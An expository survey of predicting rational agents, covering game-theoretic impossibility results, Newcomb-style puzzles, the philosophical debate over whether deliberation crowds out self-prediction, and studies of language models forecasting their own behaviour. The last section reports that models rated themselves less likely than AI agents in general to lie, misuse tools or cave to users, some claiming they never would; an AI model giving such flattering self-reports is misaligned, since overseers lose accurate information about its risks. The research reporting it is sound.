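Two agents can also react to each other's expected choices when neither announces a prediction. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young study a version of matching pennies. Each day, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, player B buys player A a prize, and if they don't, A buys B one. The prize depends on the coins. For example, A gets an ice cream if both are heads and a milkshake if both are tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

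Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails, and tails is next. A predicts tails and plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, she expects A's tails and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Whenever both players are certain to play a particular side, one of them would do better by switching. So both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

A rational player chooses at random only when both options look exactly equally good. Suppose A values a win with heads at 1.02, a win with tails at 0.97 and a loss at −1. Heads and tails then look equally good only if A estimates that B will play heads with a probability of exactly 197/399 (about 49.4 percent). If the estimate is even slightly different, A always plays the better side. A's estimate depends on the history of play, and only finitely many histories are possible at any point in the game.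 If nature draws A's tastes from a continuous range, the probability that any of these estimates makes heads and tails exactly equally good for A is zero.

This argument covers players who think only about the current day. Foster and Young extend it to players who care about the future. They assume that:

- the underlying game has two players, one's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both players to give each of their options some chance;
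- nature adds a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs;
- both players always maximize their expected payoff, with future payoffs discounted, and learn about each other only from the choices they see.

A player *learns to predict* if the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the opponent's actual ones shrinks to zero. Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles close to an equilibrium. The result holds for any starting beliefs and any method of learning, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

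An outside observer may do better than the players. If each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, and the observer can predict them. The theorem also depends on exact maximization. If the players use softmax instead, their probabilities change smoothly with their predictions, so there is always a pair of predictions that would be correct if the players held them, although the players may not find it.

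### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more hopeful result in 1993. In their model, players start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by the rules of probability. The players learn to predict each other if each player's beliefs give the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. They called this condition a grain of truth.

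John Nachbar argued in 1997 that it is hard to find plausible beliefs that meet this condition in games like matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. If A comes to believe that B plays heads 48 percent of the time, A's best response is to play one side for certain. B reasons the same way, so neither player is actually tossing a coin. Both are wrong about the other, and more data won't correct them because they never considered any other possibility.

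To satisfy the condition, the players need a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to their beliefs about that set. The set of ordinary programs doesn't qualify, because no program can compute the best response to a mixture of all programs. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein found a suitable set using reflective oracles. An agent with access to such an oracle can compute a best response to other agents with access to the same oracle, so its own strategy is in the set.

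This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose proof requires payoffs from a continuous range. Leike and his colleagues consider only environments that a program can describe with the oracle's help, which can be put in a numbered list. They also found that agents that always maximize may never learn to act well in an unknown environment. Agents come close to equilibrium if they instead pick one hypothesis at random, act on it for a while and then pick again.

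*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a reflective oracle exists for programs with any finite number of possible outputs, and that a search procedure can approximate its answers. Each stage of the search halves the spacing between the probabilities it considers. The approximations converge to the oracle's answers, but in general nobody can tell how close they are at a given stage. The result shows that such agents could hold consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't show that anyone could calculate those beliefs in a reasonable time.

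### An opponent that is easy to predict but hard to exploit

An agent that can predict exactly how another will react may still be unable to find its own best plan. Suppose a shop charges a high or a low price each day. A visit is worth 1 to a customer when the price is low and −1 when it is high. The shop earns 3 from a visit at the high price and nothing at the low price. The customer visits as long as visiting every day so far would have been worth at least as much in total as staying at home. If the shop keeps the price low for 50 days, it can then charge the high price for 50 days before the customer stops coming.

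With two prices, this is easy to plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies games with many options and a learner that uses multiplicative weights, a standard method. This learner is a softmax agent. It values each option at the total that option would have earned so far, and its precision parameter sets how strongly it responds to past results. Anyone who knows the payoffs and the history can calculate its probabilities with a little arithmetic.

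Assos and colleagues nevertheless proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time procedure can always find a nearly optimal sequence of actions against this learner. In the worst case, the procedure's total reward over T rounds falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to T, so the shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The proof uses a travelling salesman problem where every distance is 1 or 2. The optimizer's actions represent links between towns, and a sequence of actions that earned nearly the maximum would reveal a nearly shortest tour. Finding a tour within about 0.18 percent of the shortest is NP-hard.

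Each of the optimizer's actions changes the learner's later choices, so the optimizer has to compare whole sequences of actions. An observer trying to predict the optimizer has the same difficulty. Predicting the optimizer may therefore take a lot of computation, even though predicting the learner takes little.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proved that the problem remains hard even when the optimizer can randomize. The result also covers many other learners that rarely choose an option whose past total is far behind another's.

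Planning is much easier if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In each round, the optimizer can simply make the best reply to the learner's current probabilities. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the optimizer's total payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most a bound on the learner's regret, which is how much more the learner could have earned by sticking to its best single option. For standard learners, this shortfall becomes negligible per round in a long game. The earlier paper *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that if such a learner adjusts continuously instead of in rounds, the optimizer can do best by repeating one fixed mixture of actions, which a fast procedure can find.

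### When the agent can simulate its predictor

An agent with more computing power than its predictor can act against its prediction, but sometimes the agent would do better to be predictable. One example is "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that the philosopher Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

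In Drescher's version, the predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and does so to learn whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

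An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor and always took only the closed box would get $1 million. The more powerful agent could do as well if, before running the simulation, it committed to taking only that box and the predictor could tell that it had. Without that commitment, it loses because it treats the prediction as fixed, even though the prediction depends on how the agent responds to it.

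## Does deliberating rule out predicting one's own choice?

In Drescher's problem, someone else predicts the agent's choice. Some philosophers claim that an agent predicting its own choice can't, while deliberating, rationally hold an option-credence, which is a probability that it will choose a particular option. Isaac Levi's slogan for this claim is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, illustrates the thesis with a choice between red and white wine at dinner. In the afternoon, the diner may think she is 70 percent likely to have red, and the waiter may think so all evening. But once she starts to decide, according to the thesis, she can't rationally give red a probability of 70 percent or any other figure. The thesis applies only to the probabilities she gives her own options while she is choosing. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*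 (2019) distinguishes it from the related claim that an observer with full information about a free agent can't always predict its choice.

### How strong is the claim?

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. Many philosophers and decision theorists have held some version of this, including Carl Ginet, Richard Jeffrey and Levi. The strong thesis is that the agent gives its options no probabilities at all. Its main defenders are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn.

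Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, amends the weak thesis. The diner can be certain that she will have one wine or the other, but she must regard each as a serious possibility. Levi adds that a probability of 0 doesn't always rule something out. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads wouldn't settle at one half is 0, but this could conceivably happen.

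On a more modest version of the thesis, option-credences are possible but have no use in deliberation. Levi accepts that an agent could hold them without contradiction, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation. Spohn and Itzhak Gilboa state their versions mainly as advice to theorists not to include such probabilities in a model of a rational agent. Huw Price has argued for the strong thesis, but Hájek reports that Price more recently suggested a weaker view, on which a deliberating agent may have option-credences that play no part in guiding the decision.

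### Betting on one's own drink

A common way to measure a person's probabilities is to see which bets she will accept. Suppose a bet costs 1 and returns 5 if a certain event happens. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should buy it if she thinks the event's probability is above 1/5. Now suppose red wine is worth 10 to the diner and white 9.5, and someone offers her this bet on her drinking white.

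| | Drinks red | Drinks white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the bet | 10 | 9.5 |
| Accepts the bet | 9 | 13.5 |

Her best plan is to accept the bet and drink white, even if, before she heard the offer, she was almost certain to drink red. Accepting shows that she prefers 13.5 to 10, but not how likely she thought she was to drink white.

Spohn argued in 1977 that only the net gain from winning such a bet matters, not the odds. If the bet costs 0.1 and returns 0.5, the odds are the same as before, but white is worth only 9.9, so she refuses. If it costs 10 and returns 11, the odds are much worse, but white is worth 10.5, so she accepts. No single betting rate separates the bets she accepts from those she refuses. If a probability is a betting rate, she therefore doesn't have a probability for drinking white.

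Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to drink white once she has bet on it. Betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance she will drink red anyway, the bet that costs 10 is worth 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.4 to her, so she should refuse it. To restore the argument, Spohn would have to assume that she is certain of her future choice, which the weak thesis rules out.

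Another form of the argument doesn't need certainty. Offering her the bet makes her more likely to drink white, so the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz points out that this also applies to next week's dinner, although Levi allows people to have probabilities for their future choices. We could imagine that she forgets the bet right after making it, so that it can't affect what she drinks next week, but she has no time to forget it if she is choosing now.

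Rabinowicz therefore accepts that the diner has no betting rate for her current options, but he concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates. Hájek gives an example without deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he would win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. The bet interferes with the event, yet he clearly has a probability of falling asleep. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), James Joyce similarly thinks the betting argument shows only that credences about one's own current choices are difficult to measure.

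Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could in principle measure a person's probabilities for her own choices. The diner commits to a bet that pays 1 if she drinks white, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Since she might be on either side, the commitment gives her no reason to prefer either wine. Suppose her probability of drinking white is 0.3. At a price of 0.3, buying and selling are both worth 0 on average, but buying at 0.4 or selling at 0.2 loses 0.1 on average. If she judges the commitment by its worse side, she will accept it only at a price of 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that the method isn't practical, because people are rarely completely uncertain about which side they will be on.

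### Levi's version and his reply

Levi's own betting argument treats the wine and the bet as one decision. Suppose the bet pays 1 if the diner drinks red. If she pays a price P and drinks red, she gets 11 − P, while red without the bet is worth 10. She should therefore be willing to pay anything up to the prize of 1. If this price measures her probability, she is certain that she will drink red. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option for her, so red is her only option and therefore her best one. This would happen in every decision, so the rules of rational choice would never exclude any available option. Levi rejects that result and concludes that she shouldn't have probabilities for her options that also determine the value of bets.

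Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, the diner may be willing to pay 1 for the bet and drink red, but not to pay 1 for it if she might still drink white.

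Levi answers that this doubt doesn't belong in the problem. If the diner is deciding about both the wine and the bet, she must assume that she will carry out whichever combination she chooses. She could assess the bet "on its own" only if the wine weren't up to her, and then she wouldn't be deliberating about it. In his view, Rabinowicz's objection therefore supports the thesis.

Levi seems right that a deliberating agent has no reason to treat the bet separately, but this only confirms that the bet doesn't measure a belief. His conclusion that the agent shouldn't have the belief also requires the premise that a probability is useless unless it determines the value of bets and other options. His argument therefore depends on whether an agent's credences about its own choices have any other use.

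### What would option-credences be for?

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own choices play no part in its decision. The agent considers what each option would lead to, how likely the results are and how much it likes them, and then chooses the option it likes best. Leonard Savage's classic theory of decision works this way. As *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) explains, Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, and gives probabilities only to the states.

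Hájek replies that other theories do use option-credences, and that these probabilities could exist even if decision theory had no use for them. Their first job is to describe the agent's uncertainty about what will happen, including what it will do. He gives several further uses:

- In Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, the value of an act A depends on the probability of each state S given A. The usual definition of this is P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it requires a probability for the act. Hájek and Rabinowicz both note that a theorist can avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic.
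- Game theorists use them to define some kinds of equilibrium. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player allows for a tiny probability that any player, including herself, will make a move by mistake.
- In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of options that look better than average, and recalculates until one of them is almost certain. Frank Arntzenius uses a similar process in which the agent can stop at a probability between 0 and 1.

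Rabinowicz adds that option-credences can save effort. If an option looks poor at first and the agent thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she has little reason to spend much time on it. He also asks why an agent should give up a probability that does no harm. When the diner starts deliberating over the wine list, her past orders are still good evidence of what she will choose.

Causal decision theory provides the clearest case where an option-credence can change which act a theory recommends. The theory asks what an act would cause, and it gives an act a the value

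U(a) = Σ P(K) V(a, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, which describes how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and V(a, K) is the value of act a if K is true. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes David Lewis's requirement that the probabilities of these hypotheses be unconditional, so that the agent uses the same probabilities for every act.

When the hypotheses are correlated with the agent's choice, their probabilities depend on its option-credences. Suppose a man in Damascus learns that Death will meet him tomorrow either there or in Aleppo. Death has already picked the city by predicting where the man will be, and such predictions are right 90 percent of the time. If the man thinks he is 80 percent likely to go to Aleppo, the probability that Death will be there is

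0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Going to Aleppo then gives him a 26 percent chance of surviving, and staying gives him 74 percent, so he should stay. But if this conclusion makes him 80 percent likely to stay, the figures reverse and he should go. The two options are equally good only when he thinks he is 50 percent likely to go. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) analyses a version of this problem in which he ends his deliberation 47.4 percent likely to flee.

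In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. But the agent's probabilities for its choice and for the box's contents still constrain each other. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and the agent thinks the closed box is 90 percent likely to be full, its probability of taking only that box must be (0.9 − 0.01) / 0.98, or about 91 percent.

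Levi accepts this calculation but draws the opposite conclusion. If a problem forces the agent to have option-credences, he says, it isn't a proper decision problem, so it can't show that causal decision theory gives better or worse advice than its rivals. His position is consistent, but it rules out situations that seem easy to describe, such as the man's choice between two cities. Hájek points out that agents would also lose credences about things other than their own choices. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't assign a probability to her worrying.

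### Is there something special about one's own actions?

Many people find the thesis attractive because of what it seems to imply about agency. Price has argued that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else, since she knows her past choices and may notice a slight leaning towards red that nobody else can detect. Price has also argued that her authority over her own actions overrides any prediction. Hájek thinks this authority is a reason for her to assign a probability to her choice, since the waiter lacks it and is still allowed to assign one.

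A third argument is that deliberating assumes one is an agent, while predicting assumes one is merely an object moved by outside causes. Jennie Louise discusses this argument without clearly endorsing it. But the waiter can predict the diner's choice by imagining how she will weigh her reasons, which treats her as an agent. Hájek sees no contradiction in the diner predicting her own choice in the same way.

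In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accuses Hájek of parodying the agency argument and missing the most plausible version of the thesis. She thinks the choice of wine is too easy to reveal the problem, so she borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić, in which a woman who has kept about 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions is deciding whether to run a marathon. Believing that she will keep up the training goes against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train.

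Vavova compares this runner with one who always keeps up her training but has only a 30 percent chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to think about her chances the way the second does, because training is up to her and winning a lottery isn't. Treating her own effort as a matter of luck could even make her fail.

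Vavova claims that deliberation "complicates" prediction, so that the same figure plays a different role for the person deciding. This is a much weaker thesis than the one Hájek attacks. She doesn't conclude that the runner should have no probability of training. Someone who wants to quit smoking, for example, needs to know how often people fail, so that she can arrange support and avoid quitting at a stressful time. Vavova suggests that the runner might put her chance of success above her past rate, or treat that rate as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery, but she doesn't work out either idea formally. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly rejects a complete ban on using self-prediction in deliberation but defends some limits.

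One can question even the weak thesis. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes a woman considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, whose judgement she trusts, confidently tells her that she will. She is now certain that she will adopt, but she still has to decide, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as sufficient. She doesn't need to forget what her friend said as she works through the reasons and begins to agree with them.

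Hieronymi thinks people confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of a fatal illness. The outcome is uncertain, but no decision can affect it. With the adoption, the outcome is certain because the decision is certain, and it won't happen unless she makes that decision. The adoption example is a convincing counterexample to the claim that certainty always makes deliberation impossible or irrational, though her prediction relies on evidence from someone else. Hieronymi acknowledges that if she had reached the prediction by weighing the reasons herself, she might have made the decision in doing so.

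### What Liu and Price think is right in the thesis

Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. In Frank Ramsey's theory of 1926, to have a probability is to be disposed to choose some gambles over others. An agent can't have probabilities in this sense about the choice he is making now, so within the theory, deliberating does rule out predicting one's own choice. But the theory is easy to extend. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone assistant estimates what he will do from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the phone's estimates as part of his beliefs, he does have probabilities about his own choice.

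Joyce's agent also has beliefs about what she will do, because Joyce counts an intention as partly such a belief. These beliefs are unusual because they make themselves true. Her growing belief that she will choose red wine is also a growing intention to drink it, so the belief provides its own evidence. Joyce therefore says that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think Ramsey and Levi would agree with Joyce if they used the words as he does.

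*Heart of DARCness* (2019) traces the valid core of the thesis to a feature of self-knowledge that philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally consider the weather, not your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally consider what to do. You learn the answer by deciding, whereas an observer has to learn it from evidence about you. While you are deciding, your prediction depends on your reasons, so using it as one of those reasons would be circular.

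This limits how an agent can use an option-credence, but it doesn't show that the agent can't have one. It also allows for cases where a prediction affects an option's results. The runner can plan around her record of giving up, and the man in Damascus can treat his own leanings as evidence about where Death will be. It would be circular, though, to argue that one should do something just because one is going to do it.

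### The $5 and the $10

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealized reasoning agents mathematically, have found a similar circularity that leads an agent to make an obviously bad choice. In *Embedded Agency*, published in 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and its program works as follows:

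1. Search all proofs up to a certain length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

The agent gets whichever bill it takes, so one would expect it to take the $10. But in formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true.

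Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason about S in this way:

1. Suppose my search finds a proof of S.
2. Then I will take the $5, because $5 is more than nothing.
3. I will get $5, so the first half of S will be true. I won't take the $10, so the second half will be true as well.
4. So if my search finds a proof of S, S is true.

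According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. A version of the theorem holds for proof searches of limited length, if the limit is high enough. So the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. S is true because the agent does take the $5, but the agent is wrong to treat S as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

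A rule called "playing chicken with the universe" blocks such proofs. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that bill. If it finds none, it compares the two options using a second proof search. The first search must cover somewhat longer proofs than the second.

Suppose, for contradiction, that there were a proof of S short enough for the second search to find. The rules of the situation also give a short proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10". The agent can't get both nothing and $10, so the two proofs together show that the agent won't take the $10. This combined proof is only slightly longer than the proof of S, so the first search would have found it and the agent would have taken the $10, making the proof's conclusion false. That can't happen if the proof system proves only true statements, so there is no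 such proof of S, and the agent takes the $10.

The agent resembles a counterpredictive agent, but it never has to defy a prediction, because its search never finds one. The rule is a formal counterpart of Levi's weak thesis, since it prevents the agent from ruling out any of its options before comparing them. An observer with more time can still predict the choice by running the program and proving that the agent will take the $10, but this proof is too long for the agent's own search to find.

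The rule also doesn't prevent the agent from having probabilities for its options, and these can help with a related problem. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't evaluate that option, because the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Giving every option a positive probability avoids this. For agents that evaluate their options in this way, the problem supports a ban on certainty, but not a ban on having probabilities for options. It also doesn't count against Hieronymi's example, because a person who is sure she will adopt a child doesn't infer from this that every conceivable thing would happen if she didn't.

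### Deciding as an unfinished calculation

An agent can assign probabilities to its options before it has worked out which one it will choose. So limits on computation don't support the crowding-out thesis, even though they often keep an agent from knowing its choice until it has done the work of choosing. Suppose an agent is certain that it will pack the best set from the four-item sack but hasn't yet compared the nine sets that fit. It might start by giving each set a probability of 1/9. Once it finds that A and D are worth 46, it can rule out the empty pack and the four single items, none of which is worth more than 30. It could then give each of the four remaining pairs a probability of 1/4. When it has finished the comparison, it is certain that it will pack B and C.

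If the agent is certain that it will choose the best pack, it must give "B and C is the best pack" and "I will choose B and C" the same probability. A defender of the strong thesis therefore can't dismiss these probabilities as being about arithmetic and not about the agent's choice. To avoid option-credences, the agent would have to give up either its probabilities about the arithmetic or its certainty that it will choose well. Being 99 percent sure instead of certain wouldn't be enough, because the two probabilities would still be within one percentage point of each other.

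The same example answers part of Levi's argument about the rules of choice. He thought that if an agent were certain to choose rationally, only the best options would remain possible for it, so the rules would have nothing to exclude. Hájek replies that the agent may still have to work out which options are best, and until it does, inferior ones remain serious possibilities. An agent that could immediately see which options were best wouldn't need to deliberate, so the limits on computation that make deliberation necessary are also a reason to have option-credences.

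Lloyd's argument that deciders can't in general know their decisions without simulating the whole process therefore doesn't support the strong thesis. At most, it supports the claim that some agents can't be certain of their choice before they finish deliberating. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to the results of calculations that are still running. For example, Lloyd could have expected to order his usual lunch while he was still reading the menu.

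Option-credences can even reduce the work of deciding, as Rabinowicz suggested. The chess engine Leela uses something like them. Its network predicts which moves its search will favor, and these predictions help determine which moves the search examines.

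## How well do language models predict their own behaviour?

Unlike Leela, a language model can predict its own choices in words. Researchers test this by asking a model what it would do in some situation, then putting it in that situation in a separate conversation and comparing the two answers. A model can predict correctly without knowing anything about itself if most models would do the same thing. Researchers therefore also test how well a second model predicts the first model's choices, or ask the first model the same question about AI agents in general.

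If a model is asked which country it would name, it can answer by just naming one. Researchers therefore usually ask it for a property of the answer, such as its second letter.

### Models trained to forecast themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 examples of this kind about their own answers, without letting them write out any reasoning. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

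Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its answer by first computing the answer internally and then working out the property. To give the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first arrive at "Fuji" and then at "u". This would explain why, when the answer was long, the models did no better than always guessing the most common result. For example, they couldn't predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, perhaps because a whole review is too much to simulate first. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

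In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where GPT-4o's answers changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, although the extra training included no forecasts.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probability a model gave each sentence with its answer when asked which was better English. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical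 model's. They found no such advantage in this experiment or in a second one on choosing the next word.

These models had no training in self-prediction, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but similarity could still explain the earlier result. Even the retrained GPT-4o was more similar to itself than to its earlier version. The explanation matters less to someone who only wants a forecast. If similarity explains the advantage, a very similar model would predict the model's behaviour as well as the model itself would.

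### Forecasting tendencies

Developers have more use for forecasts of a model's tendencies, such as how often it will lie under pressure or misuse a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six laboratories on nine evaluations of such behaviour, running three of the models both with and without written reasoning. Each evaluation measures how often a behaviour occurs under many conditions. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, with each exam subject as a separate condition. The score for a set of forecasts is their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

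| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
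| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, from the test questions | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about the model itself worked about as well as asking about agents in general. The models' forecasts from the test questions also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Other models' measured behaviour was the best predictor on average, and it can be used without asking the model anything.

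Self-knowledge can help only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliably measurable variation in the test of factual ability was specific to each model. In the tests of whether agents break policies, the figure was as high as 97 percent, so a model had much more to know about itself. Yet the correlations for self-forecasts from the test questions were only 0.11 and 0.22 on the two evaluations of this kind, perhaps partly because the model saw only the start of a long interaction.

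Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, consistently lowered their forecasts of harmful behaviour. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. Some models forecast that they would never show the behaviour. Llama 3.3, for example, forecast that it would never give in to a user's objections on any subject, so its forecasts didn't help identify the riskier subjects.

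Self-forecasts from the test questions added a little predictive power beyond other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12, but this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the margin of error does not rule out a small advantage.

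### Training changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at forecasting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their forecasts partly described their behaviour before training. Published election forecasts have the same fixed-point problem, so repeating the process may or may not make the models' forecasts match their behaviour.

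The improvement was also narrow, since training on rates didn't improve forecasts from the exact questions and training on single answers didn't improve forecasts of rates. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model produces a single answer, the information about that answer is present in the same pass, so training can connect it to a report, whereas no single pass contains a rate across hundreds of situations.

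Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to report facts about their own processing, such as which token they considered third most likely at a given point in a text. He argues that the correct answers used in training should come from the model's current version, because answers from older versions describe a state the model is no longer in. He reports that models can learn such tasks without losing other abilities. However, these facts each concern one point in a text rather than a general tendency.

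Some models can also detect changes in their current state without training for that task. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Detecting a pattern already present is different from predicting a choice the model hasn't yet computed.

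### Forecasting a conclusion before reasoning

When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, a good forecast of its conclusion could save most of the work. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested such forecasts on 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each, chosen because three models used as judges disagreed about them. They collected three sets of probabilities from each model:

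- its gut answer, without written reasoning;
- its forecast, also without written reasoning, of what it would conclude after thinking step by step;
- its actual conclusion after written reasoning, averaged over 10 runs.

If p is the actual probability of an option and q is the forecast, the mismatch is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the two options

Suppose the model's average conclusion is 70 percent for the first option, its gut answer is 90 percent and its forecast is 60 percent. The mismatch is then about 0.15 for the gut answer and 0.02 for the forecast. In the experiment, GPT 5.2's forecasts were on average much closer to its conclusions than its gut answers were, so the forecasts weren't good merely because reasoning left the gut answers unchanged.

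The prompt for the forecast may simply have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that in a different model, Qwen3-32B, this prompt spread attention over more of the text at one late layer. Copying that attention pattern into the gut run accounted for 23.9 percent of the shift between the two answers. They conjecture that the wider attention allows a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking what any careful reasoner would conclude might work just as well.

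The study also compared models' forecasts of themselves with other models' forecasts of them. Across this task and three others, such as naming a particular word in a future answer, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average (p = 0.021). But similarity could explain this advantage too, because the comparison was with an average of other models rather than with a nearly identical one. The experiment also doesn't test whether deliberation crowds out prediction, because the forecasts and the reasoning came from separate runs.

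### Reading the answer from inside the model

Researchers can also forecast a model's conclusion without asking, by training a probe, a simple program like the one that read the next move from the internal values of Leela's network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a calculator, after reasoning about a user's request. Their probe estimates

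P(tool) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

where x is the list of internal values just before the reasoning starts, and training sets the weights w. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random case where the model used a tool above a random case where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. With two models and two benchmarks, the probe scored above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. Its predictions agreed more than 80 percent of the time with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning.

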